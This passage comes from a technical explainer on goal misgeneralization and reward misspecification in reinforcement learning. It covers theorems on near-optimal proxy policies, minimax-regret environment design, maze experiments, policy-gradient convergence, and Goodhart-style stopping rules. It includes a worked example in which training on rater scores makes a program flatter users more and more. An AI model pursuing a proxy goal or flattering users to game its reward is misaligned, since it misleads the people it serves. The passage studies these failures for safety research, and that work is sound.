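| Intended goal, 3% chance of failure | 0.9700 | No | 0.97 |

Exact optimality would have excluded the proxy policy, whose regret is 0.0095, because a training-optimal policy must earn the best return in every level that training can produce, however rare. Any tolerance of 0.0095 or more allows it again. Lowering the tolerance does not favour the intended goal unless it is set below 0.0095. A tolerance of 0.015, for example, excludes the policy that fails 2% of the time but keeps the proxy policy, which ignores the cheese.

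Relaxing training-optimality therefore makes the conclusion more worrying when 0 < α ≤ ε. It changes nothing when α = 0, since a proxy policy is then already optimal in training. Exact optimality also doesn't help with a deployment level that training could never have produced.

The danger does not switch off as soon as ε drops below α. Suppose that deployment draws its distinguishing levels in the same proportions as training does, and let d be the policy's average regret in those levels. They contribute αd to its training regret, so an ε-optimal policy satisfies

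d ≤ ε/α

With α = 0.01, a training regret of 0.001 could correspond to a deployment regret of 0.1, and a training regret of 0.005 to one of 0.5. A policy with the larger regret might ignore the cheese in half of the levels where the cheese is away from the corner. Regret can thus be up to 1/α times larger in deployment than in training, here 100 times. The designers are safe if training regret is small compared with α, which is harder to achieve the rarer the corrective levels are.

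The policy in the proof is goal-optimal for the proxy, because it gets the best possible proxy return in every level, but the argument doesn't require this. An agent that pursued the corner imperfectly would still miss most of the cheese, and its mistakes would help only when it reached the cheese by accident. Such accidents were common in CoinRun, so C would have to be much smaller than 0.9 there.

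A large C also doesn't necessarily mean that the policy does harm. Theorem 1 sets the lowest return at 0 but doesn't specify the value of deploying no agent, which Marklund and colleagues call the baseline value. The same shortfall of 0.9 could therefore describe a useless agent, such as a mouse that sits in the corner, or a disastrous one.

### Minimising the worst regret

A different training objective closes the gap. The minimax expected regret objective scores a policy by its regret on whichever mix of levels is worst for it:

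minimise over policies π: the maximum, over all mixes Λ of levels, of G(π, Λ)

Here G(π, Λ) is the expected regret of π on the mix Λ. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the worst mix can consist of only the level where π has the most regret. The objective is therefore equivalent to minimising regret in the worst level.

By Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, every policy within ε of optimal for minimax regret is also within ε of the best expected return in deployment, for any mix of levels. Since the policy can see the level, some policy is optimal in all of them and has a worst regret of zero. An ε-optimal policy therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mix. Conversely, a policy within ε of optimal on every mix is ε-optimal for minimax regret. In the example, the proxy policy has a worst regret of 0.95, far above the tolerance of 0.02.

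The same tolerance is much harder to meet under this objective. A policy with a 2% chance of failing in each level has a worst regret of 0.02 and qualifies, but a policy that always fails in the same 2% of levels has a worst regret of 1, even though its average return is the same. Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun network, for example, had a small average regret, but its regret in levels where an enemy hid a buzzsaw could have been large. Theorem 2 avoids the worrying conclusion by assuming a degree of reliability that networks with good average scores often lack.

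An imperfect search for the worst mix weakens the guarantee only gradually. If the search always finds a mix whose regret is within δ of the worst, the policy ends up within ε + δ of optimal in deployment. Hidden information weakens the guarantee more. Suppose that some levels put the cheese behind one of two identical doors and let the mouse open only one. Any policy will have a regret of at least 0.5 for at least one of the cheese's two positions. A policy could then miss the cheese half the time in levels where the cheese is in plain view without raising its worst regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting stagnation, in which training keeps returning to levels where regret cannot fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective along the lines of that paper would restore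 the guarantee.

Minimising regret works, whereas the more obvious remedy of maximising return in the worst level fails because the worst level is one that no policy can solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried maximising worst-level return on the mouse maze. For most training mixes, the algorithm that chose the training levels filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. The resulting policies did badly everywhere. Minimising regret avoids this problem because a policy has no regret in a level where no other policy could have done better.

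Some results about suboptimal agents weaken much more slowly than Theorem 1 as the agent moves further from optimal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, and that achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the probability of an optimal agent. They prove that an observer who offers the agent either-or goals, and sees which option it tries, can estimate how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. For an outcome with true probability P, the error is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With P = 0.5 and n = 101, this bound is 0.071 for an optimal agent, 0.071 at δ = 0.02, and 0.10 at δ = 0.5. The bound grows slowly because the agent must keep to its failure rate on every goal, whereas an ε-optimal policy may put all its failures in situations that are rare in training. The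 requirement is demanding, since *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suboptimal deterministic policy without memory will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 once the goals are long enough, and instead bounds the error for one transition at a time. But when Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals in a random environment with 20 states, the average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n.

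### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three mazes, each on a 13 × 13 grid. "Cheese in the corner" is the example above. In "cheese on a dish", the proxy goal is a dish that usually lies under the cheese, and collecting either one ends the episode. In "keys and chests", the mouse earns reward for opening chests and needs a key for each. Training levels mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key makes sense. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting spare ones.

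The standard method, domain randomization, draws fresh levels from a fixed mix and trains on them with a policy gradient algorithm. The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the trained policies on distinguishing levels. In cheese in the corner and in keys and chests, policies kept pursuing the proxy until α reached about 10%. In cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this, and in CoinRun 2% sharply reduced failures. The policies that failed still did well in ordinary levels and earned high proxy returns in distinguishing levels, so incompetence does not explain their failures.

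A shortage of examples does not explain these failures. Each run in the cheese in the corner environment lasted 200 million steps, in batches of 128 steps from each of 256 copies of the environment. If each copy started one new level per batch, a run included about 1.6 million levels. At α = 1%, where the policies still went to the corner, roughly 16,000 of those levels were distinguishing. But a policy that ignored the cheese in every distinguishing level lost at most 1% of the available return.

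Regret-based environment design is meant to approximate the minimax objective. An algorithm called the adversary estimates the policy's regret in many levels, and training concentrates on the levels with the highest estimates. The simpler of the two versions, prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels drawn from the ordinary training mix. ACCEL, the other version, also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding or removing walls. In the main experiments, these changes could produce variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

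The adversary also requires the best possible return in each level. The researchers compared a practical estimate, the highest return the policy had earned in that level, with the true value, which a separate program calculated. For keys and chests, that program checked 21,600 possible collection orders in each level.

In most cases, the adversary picked distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the underlying mix, and the policies learned the intended goal at values of α where domain randomization failed. In cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at α = 1%, and some succeeded at lower values. ACCEL with the true best return was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested.

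The methods that had to estimate the best return did less well. If a policy has never reached the cheese in some level, its highest return there is zero, so its estimated regret is also zero and the adversary misses the behaviour it is supposed to expose. In keys and chests, where a policy seldom earns a high return by chance when chests are scarce, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. This matters for Theorem 2, which allows a policy that is not exactly optimal but needs an adversary that can detect a large shortfall. In practice, that requires knowing how well an optimal policy would do.

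An adversary also cannot select levels that it never encounters. Below some value of α, most of the regret-based methods failed too, and at α = 0 the main versions had no distinguishing levels to find. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese freely, it created its own distinguishing levels and prevented the failure even at α = 0, but this depended on the designers knowing that the cheese's position was worth changing. Tests with the cheese in 122 positions in one maze also found positions where a policy failed although it succeeded elsewhere, and one such position is enough to give a policy a high worst-case regret.

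Other researchers have focused on reaching the objective. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (January 2026) describes the guarantee as conditional: given suitable rewards, a policy can solve every solvable level if it and the adversary reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that provably converges, rather than assuming convergence, and it beat earlier methods in two of three environments. However, their objective is nonconvex, and for such problems convergence generally means settling where small changes no longer help, whereas Theorem 2 needs a policy close to the global minimum.

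Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI does, because a more capable system should also be a more capable adversary. A better adversary would help find rare levels, but it would not correct a reward function that is wrong in those levels.

Designers could instead keep the ordinary objective and train for longer, which should lower ε. The researchers tried this in cheese on a dish, extending domain randomization from 200 million to 1,500 million steps. At α = 0.001, the policies gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower values of α, the extra training helped less and less, and even 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

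The direction of the effect agrees with Theorem 1, but the experiment does not show whether the effect comes from a smaller shortfall or from more distinguishing levels. By the same count as before, a run of 200 million steps at α = 0.001 includes about 1,600 distinguishing levels, and the policies still failed at that point. A run of 1,500 million steps at α = 0.0001 includes only about 1,200. If policies only need to meet enough of these levels, the longer run should also fail.

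### Which near-optimal policy training finds

Theorem 1 proves that the set of ε-optimal policies contains a bad one. The set includes every policy with a high enough return, but a training run produces only one policy and does not pick it at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias. The theorem gives no estimate of how likely training is to end with the proxy policy.

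The result depends little on the proxy, because the proof keeps the training regret below ε using only the fact that returns in distinguishing levels cannot be negative. A mouse that stands still whenever the cheese is away from the corner is therefore also ε-optimal in the example, and so is one that runs to the bottom-right corner in those levels. Few people would expect training to produce either policy, since the network would have to learn a pointless exception to a rule that already works. "Go to the top-left corner" is more plausible because it is one simple rule that works in 99% of training levels. Theorem 1 does not involve simplicity, so it does not distinguish between the three policies.

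An experiment with the dish shows that such differences can decide the outcome. The network receives each maze as a stack of grids, one of which marks the cheese. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish, which the researchers intended as a slight bias towards the proxy. With only one dish grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small values of α, but additional grids made it much more likely to fail. The extra copies add no information and change no rewards, so for a given α and ε the same behaviours are near-optimal with one copy or six, but the number of copies affected which of those behaviours the network learned.

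This also limits what we can conclude from the measured thresholds. Domain randomization needed ten times as many distinguishing levels in "cheese in the corner" (10%) as in "cheese on a dish" (1%). Without an independent measurement of ε, attributing the difference to a larger ε in the first environment only restates the result. These thresholds describe particular networks, mazes and training lengths, so we shouldn't assume they hold for other systems.

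Other results have the same logical form. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma on goal misgeneralization in which the training process may output any capable agent that optimises the training objective, so the proof only needs to exhibit one such agent that pursues another goal outside training. The two goals have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training, which corresponds to α = 0, so the proof does not rely on relaxing optimality. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves a result closer to Theorem 1, about reward functions learned from data. A low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. Similarly, under the bound d ≤ ε/α, a small enough ε is safe for a fixed α, but a fixed ε becomes unsafe when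 α is small enough.

Proving that such a policy is possible is still enough to refute some arguments for safety. Suppose a developer reports that a system earns 99% of the best possible return on new levels from the training mix, and concludes that it has learned the intended goal. The proxy policy in the example would pass the same test. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) makes this point about image classifiers and other predictors. It defines an ε-optimal set of predictors and notes that held-out data from the training distribution cannot distinguish between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar scores, and warns that these predictors may behave quite differently on other data.

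Testing for the difference directly is not always practical either. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) derives lower bounds on the number of queries an auditor needs when many policies are near-optimal and the auditor can only observe behaviour. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), researchers trained several policies on the same data and verified that they behaved identically in the original environment. The policies still differed internally, and combinations of them could outperform single policies when conditions changed.

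The objection about selection does not apply to Theorem 2, because the theorem covers every policy in its ε-optimal set. Inductive bias matters here only because it affects whether training reaches that set, and the blind spots in the maze experiments suggest that training often does not.

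## Finite compute and the choice of when to stop

Most training runs end before the policy is as good as it could be. Usually designers stop because further improvement wouldn't be worth the extra compute. Sometimes they stop while the return is still rising because they suspect the reward function is wrong and a policy that maximised it would do something they don't want.

### What convergence theorems guarantee

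A convergence theorem gives conditions under which a training method approaches the best policy. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved the first such theorem for the softmax policy gradient, the method in the two-action example. Their theorem covers a policy stored as a table, with one adjustable number for each action in each state. If the gradient is exact, the step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8 and training episodes can start in any state, then the expected return from every state approaches the best achievable as the number of steps goes to infinity.

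The proof has to account for bad policies whose gradients are close to zero. The gradient for an action is proportional to the probability of taking it, so it is close to zero for any policy that almost always takes the same action in each state. Agarwal and colleagues first show that the return from each state never falls during training and so converges to a limit. They then assume that some action would do better than this limit and derive a contradiction.

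The condition on starting states matters most for learned goals. If training could start in every state, it would include every distinguishing situation, and with a correct reward the limit would be a policy that serves the intended goal in all of them. The original CoinRun training, by contrast, had no levels with the coin behind the agent. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that if training leaves out a state that no other state leads to, the gradient there is zero, so a tabular policy keeps its initial behaviour in that state. The convergence theorem assumes that training can start in every state, which rules out the ambiguity behind goal misgeneralization. This assumption also matters for Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target.

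Agarwal and colleagues gave no rate of convergence. Mei and colleagues proved that regret falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t, the number of steps. They also proved that regret falls no faster than another constant divided by t once t is large enough, as in the 1/(2t) tail of the two-action example. This method therefore cannot produce an exactly training-optimal policy in a finite number of steps.

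The constant in the guarantee can be very large. It includes the factors 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is 10¹² for γ = 0.99, and 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives to the best action in any state at any point in training.

Mei and colleagues illustrate the effect of c with one choice among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 is close to optimal after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, training takes more than 7,000 steps to get away from the second-best action. The average reward at the start is about 0.15, so both good actions gain, but the second-best gains over four times as fast because the policy takes it five times as often as the best. Once the policy takes the second-best action almost every time, the average reward is about 0.9. The best action is then very rare and beats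 the average by only 0.1, so it gains slowly.

A run that stops on this plateau has a regret of about 0.1 and a strong preference for the wrong action. A Boltzmann observer would conclude that the agent values the second action most.

An entropy bonus like the one Koch and colleagues used speeds up convergence, but to a different policy. Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall on the objective that includes the bonus shrinks exponentially. For a single choice, the policy that maximizes this objective is Boltzmann-rational, with β equal to 1 divided by the weight of the bonus. With a weight of 0.1, this policy takes the second-best of the three actions 27% of the time, and further training does not change that rate.

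Convergence can also be hopelessly slow from a fair start. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed environments with at most three actions per state in which the softmax policy gradient needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average regret down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. Here η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The policy starts at even odds, training starts equally often in every state, and the gradient is exact.

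The environment contains a chain of key states. If learning the right action in one key state takes T steps, learning it in the state two places later takes at least roughly T^1.5 steps. Ignoring constants, if an early state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The earlier example of choosing between a door and a corridor had the same difficulty on a small scale. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the slow progress to the probability of the best actions falling close to zero.

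This is an artificial worst case. With γ = 0.99, the construction needs at least a constant times 10¹² states. It also applies only to the plain method. For the natural policy gradient, Agarwal and colleagues prove that 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps are enough to reach a regret of ε, however many states there are. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible return if no reward exceeds 1, that is 20,000 steps. Li and colleagues think this helps explain the practical success of proximal policy optimization, a popular method related to the natural policy gradient.

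A flat training curve doesn't guarantee that the policy is optimal. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of H + 2 states in which a policy that rarely takes the right action has an exponentially small gradient. For H = 100, the gradient is at most about 10⁻¹², although the return is more than 12 below the maximum.

### Why a fixed budget leaves optimization unfinished

In 2007, Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet divided the error of a trained predictor into three parts. Approximation error is the gap between the best possible predictor and the best one the model can represent. Estimation error comes from training on a finite sample instead of the whole distribution. Optimization error comes from stopping before the model fits that sample as well as it can.

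Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound with the same parts for the natural policy gradient. It applies to policies built on a fixed set of features. Leaving out constants, the regret after T steps is at most

√((κ·ε_stat + D·ε_approx)/(1 − γ)³) + 1/((1 − γ)√T)

Here ε_stat is the estimation error, ε_approx is the approximation error, and the last term is the optimization error. The factor κ is larger when the training data cover the features poorly. The constant D is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often training starts there, so it plays a similar role to 1/α in the bound d ≤ ε/α.

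More training steps reduce only the optimization error, and they use compute that could go toward a larger network or more data. Suppose a network of size N trained for T steps uses N × T units of compute and has a regret of 1/N + 1/T. With 10,000 units, a network of size 10 can train for 1,000 steps. Its optimization error is then only 0.001, but its total regret is 0.101. A network of size 100 can train for only 100 steps, but its total regret is 0.02, half of which is optimization error, and this is the lowest regret possible with 10,000 units.

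In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI similarly found that the most efficient way to use a compute budget for language models was to train a very large model and stop well before convergence. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that it was better to train a smaller model on more data than Kaplan's team had recommended. Both studies concerned pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text.

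Efficient training produces ε-optimal policies by design, and the price of compute determines ε. The argument against the proxy goal works only if ε is smaller than α, the share of distinguishing situations, and nothing guarantees that it is. Stopping to save compute therefore makes the results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues more worrying. If regret falls like 1/t, halving α roughly doubles the number of training steps needed for the same assurance.

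### Performance ceilings in large training runs

Developers now also train language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on measuring how such training improves with compute. They trained models on maths problems and tracked the pass rate, the average share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems that they had held back. To the results they fitted the curve

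R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is compute, R(C) is the pass rate and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run, with A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid ≈ 10,900, closely predicted the second half. On this curve, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. Another 100,000 hours would have added less than 2%.

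The ceiling depended on the training recipe:

| Change to the standard recipe | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Fitted ceiling A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Khatri and colleagues put the margin of error on these ceilings at 0.02, based on three repeated runs. The longer answers and larger batches slowed progress at first, so a designer with a small compute budget would have rejected changes that improve results later.

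A ceiling is the level at which one recipe stops improving, which can be lower than the optimum, the best that any policy can achieve. A policy that solved every problem would have a pass rate of 1. Even the best policy that a given network can represent may be well above the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues ran the final calculation of the 8-billion-parameter network at higher numerical precision, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The network was the same size, so the less precise recipe was levelling off about 0.09 below what such a network could do.

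A run that has levelled off may therefore still be far from training-optimal. With ε = 0.09, the bound d ≤ ε/α excludes nothing if distinguishing situations make up 9% of training or less. Most of the failures probably come from problems that are too hard for the model, but the pass rate alone can't rule out a wrong goal.

The ceilings are uncertain. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law instead of their S-shaped curve to the first half of the longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, and leaving out more of the early data lowered this to 0.74. The run levelled off near 0.65. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a ceiling can't be identified reliably unless the run is long enough to reach it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts the plateau far beyond the compute of most runs, so most runs end while the score is still rising. It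 also finds that extrapolation is reliable up to about twice the compute in maths but more variable in coding and planning.

It is also hard to say which parts of a recipe set the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) attributes changes in the ceiling to factors such as the data, the model's architecture and the quality of the answer checker, and treats the loss function as mainly affecting efficiency. Khatri and colleagues found that the loss function shifted the ceiling of a basic recipe considerably, but made little difference once they had improved the rest of the recipe.

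More training can make a policy worse at the task it is training on. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers ran past the length limit. In other runs, with small batches, performance on separate benchmarks stagnated while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. The reward in these runs marked answers correctly, so an improving score can be misleading even when the reward is accurate.

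### Optimizing the wrong reward

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, exam results usually reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure to do well may cheat. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies the same effect in training. In the paper, the proxy reward is the reward function used in training, and the true reward is the one that captures the intended goal. The mistake here is in the reward itself, whereas an agent could learn the proxy goals in CoinRun and the mazes from a correct reward.

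Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over all steps t

The expected return is the sum of η(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions. The frequencies η of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each of its corners corresponds to a policy that never chooses at random. Each reward function defines a direction, and training moves the policy as far in that direction as the faces allow. The angle θ between the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward measures how wrong the proxy is. This angle counts only the parts of those directions that lie within the space of the polytope. When it is 0, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

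Suppose, for example, that a program receives two kinds of request equally often. It answers factual questions correctly with probability x, and when users ask for feedback on their work, it flatters them with probability y. Its answers don't affect what users ask next. Each policy is then a point (x, y) in a square, with x and y between 0 and 1. Human raters give 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for flattery, while the designers value a correct answer at 2 and flattery at −1. Up to a constant factor, the proxy return is 2x + y and the true return is 2x − y, and the angle between them is about 53°.

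Training starts with both probabilities at 0.5 and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest:

| Stage | x (correct) | y (flattery) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the edge of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Reaches the corner | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first, the program becomes both more accurate and more flattering, and the true return rises because accuracy adds more to it than flattery takes away. Once every factual answer is correct, only more flattery can raise the proxy return, so the true return falls.

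In larger problems, the path meets many faces and may turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit distance never increases along such a path. The path points less and less in the direction of the proxy reward, so the risk of losing true return grows as training continues. A policy that is optimal for the proxy can then be worse than a partly trained one, so stopping early can make the outcome less worrying.

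### A provably safe stopping rule

Suppose that the designers know an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues is to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ)·‖R‖

Here J is the proxy return, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward's direction vector within the space of the polytope. The left-hand side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in behaviour. If this gain is below the threshold, the next policy is worse than the current one under some possible true reward at an angle of at most θ from the proxy. Otherwise, the next step can't reduce the true return under any such reward. When the gain per unit never increases along the path, as with steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best guaranteed true return.

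In the example, measuring distances in the square, ‖R‖ is √5 ≈ 2.24 and sin(θ) is 0.8, so the threshold is about 1.79. The first stretch of training gains 2.24 per unit of distance, so training continues. The stretch along the edge gains only 1 per unit, so the rule stops training at the edge. This avoids the fall in true return from 1.25 to 1, but the program still flatters users three quarters of the time. The best possible true return is 2, for a program that is always correct and never flatters.

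Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small environments, including grid worlds, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and mixed them in different proportions to get proxies at various angles from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and later fell as they optimised the proxy harder. The rule prevented the fall every time.

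The rule lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might fall, even though most of the others would still rise. If the raters in the example had been right to reward flattery, the designers would have lost 0.25 out of a possible 3 by stopping at the edge.

In the preprint (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the average loss was about 10% in randomly generated problems, where half the cases lost almost nothing, and about 44% in grid worlds where the agent could fall off a cliff. A line fitted to the cases in which the true return would have dropped implies that stopping helps on average only when the drop would exceed about a fifth of the range of possible true returns. However, the line accounts for only 23% of the variation.

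In these experiments, Karwowski and colleagues varied either the weight of an entropy bonus or the β of a Boltzmann-rational policy and computed the resulting policy for each value, rather than stopping training partway. Stopping partway can give very different results. If the program in the example is trained with the natural policy gradient from even odds, which here amounts to raising β, its true return peaks at about 1.09 before falling to 1. With the plain softmax policy gradient, it peaks at about 1.01. By the time nearly all the factual answers are correct, the program already flatters users 88% of the time, so stopping early gains almost nothing. The benefit of stopping early depends on whether the training method makes the useful changes before the harmful ones.

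Karwowski and colleagues also derive an alternative to stopping, a modified objective. The policy that maximizes it has the best guaranteed true return of all policies, including those that training on the proxy would never pass through. This objective requires the same bound θ.

### What designers have to know before they stop

How well the rule works depends on how accurate the bound is. If the designers in the example believed that the angle was at most 25°, the threshold would be about 0.94, and training would continue to the corner. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that with too small a bound, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Too large a bound is safe, but it makes training stop even earlier.

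The bound cannot come from the training record. The updates to the program in the example depend only on the raters' scores, so it goes through the same policies and earns the same proxy returns whether the designers like or dislike flattery. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) proves a similar result for planning programs, which refine an action over several rounds before taking it. A stopping rule that uses only the planner's own cost estimates must stop at the same round whenever those estimates are identical, even if the best round to stop at differs.

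Designers therefore need an independent measure of what they want. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive evaluation method, such as expert judgement. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a simpler approach for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model trains against a reward model learned from people's judgements. The software evaluates the language model regularly, stops training after a set number of consecutive declines in the evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. This approach needs no bound on the angle, but the evaluation must track the intended goal better than the reward model does.

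Another idea is to estimate the angle from the reward model's accuracy. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found some early support for this in 2022, when they trained language models against reward models that imitated a "gold standard" reward. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, performance on the gold standard rose and then fell, but the effect was milder for larger reward models and for those trained on more data.

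But accuracy on test data is not enough to bound the angle. Fluri et al. explain that a low average error still allows high regret, because training moves the policy away from the situations that the data covered. A small angle would guarantee low regret, so a low average error can't guarantee a small angle. Fluri et al. also prove that similar problems persist under the kind of regularization common in RLHF. This regularization discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, so it limits optimization much as early stopping does.

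Knowing θ exactly would not prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. The reward for the coin is correct, so θ and the threshold are both 0, and the rule lets training run to the optimum. The polytope also contains only the frequencies of actions in training situations. These can be identical for an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end, in which case no stopping point can favour one agent over the other based on those frequencies.

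When a few coins are elsewhere, stopping early can make matters worse, because it may leave the policy's regret too high relative to α. The longer runs in the maze with the dish also suggested that stopping early can be harmful. Designers thus have a reason to stop early if they suspect that their reward is wrong, and to continue if they trust it but have few distinguishing situations. The training return can rise in the same way in both cases, so they need other evidence about the reward to decide.

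## What networks learn first and what early stopping preserves

A few randomly placed coins make the coin the better goal in CoinRun, but this may not have much effect if training stops early. The goal a partly trained network pursues depends on the order in which training finds the available solutions. Training can first find a solution that relies on a proxy, even when the optimal solution does not use that proxy.

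### A model that learns the proxy first

Suppose a program has to predict a number b, which is 1 or −1 with equal chance and represents the intended feature. A proxy feature, a, equals b except in a share α of cases, where it is an independent coin flip. The program's inputs are 3a and b, and its output is

f = u·3a + v·b

Both weights, u and v, start at zero. The factor of 3 makes the proxy the stronger input, just as a bright mark in an image is a stronger input than a faint one.

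Training lowers half the mean squared error between f and b by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights then obey

du/dt = 3(1 − α)(1 − v) − 9u

dv/dt = (1 − v) − 3(1 − α)u

When α is above zero, both rates are zero only at u = 0 and v = 1. The optimum therefore has zero weight on the proxy, even if the two features rarely differ. When α = 0, every pair of weights with 3u + v = 1 is optimal.

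At first, u grows three times as fast as v because its input is three times as large. The same factor multiplies its effect on the output, so the proxy's contribution grows nine times as fast. By t = 0.5 the output is roughly

f ≈ 0.9a + 0.1b

The output is exactly right whenever a = b. The features differ in only α/2 of cases, because half of the coin flips agree with b by chance. When they differ, the output is −0.8b, which has the wrong sign and a squared error of 3.24. The mean squared error is therefore 1.62α, or about 1.6% of the target's variance when α = 1%.

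From then on, only cases in which a and b differ can change the weights. The proxy's share of the output decays at a rate of about 1.8α, so the time constant is about 56 for α = 1% and 556 for α = 0.1%, compared with 0.1 in the first stage. The next table gives the proxy's coefficient in the output (3u) and the mean squared error as a percentage of the target's variance.

| Training time | Proxy coefficient, α = 1% | Error, α = 1% | Proxy coefficient, α = 0.1% | Error, α = 0.1% |
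|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.56% | 0.90 | 0.161% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.13% | 0.88 | 0.156% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.04% | 0.75 | 0.113% |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00% | 0.15 | 0.004% |

In cases where the features differ, the output has the wrong sign until t ≈ 32 for α = 1% and until t ≈ 326 for α = 0.1%. A run that stops too early scores better when these cases are rarer.

In the two-feature model, the conclusion becomes more worrying if we no longer assume that training reaches an optimum. The same happens in Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, but they prove only that a near-optimal policy with the wrong goal exists. In the two-feature model, gradient descent moves to the near-optimal solution that relies on the proxy and stays close to it for most of the run.

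If the proxy input is ka instead of 3a, the proxy's early share of the output is k²/(k² + 1). Having n copies of an input has the same effect as making a single input √n times as large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in their mazes with six identical grids. In a linear model, the dish would account for six sevenths of the early output, compared with half for a single grid. This fits their finding that extra grids made the failure more likely, although their networks were not linear.

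### Early stopping as a penalty on weights

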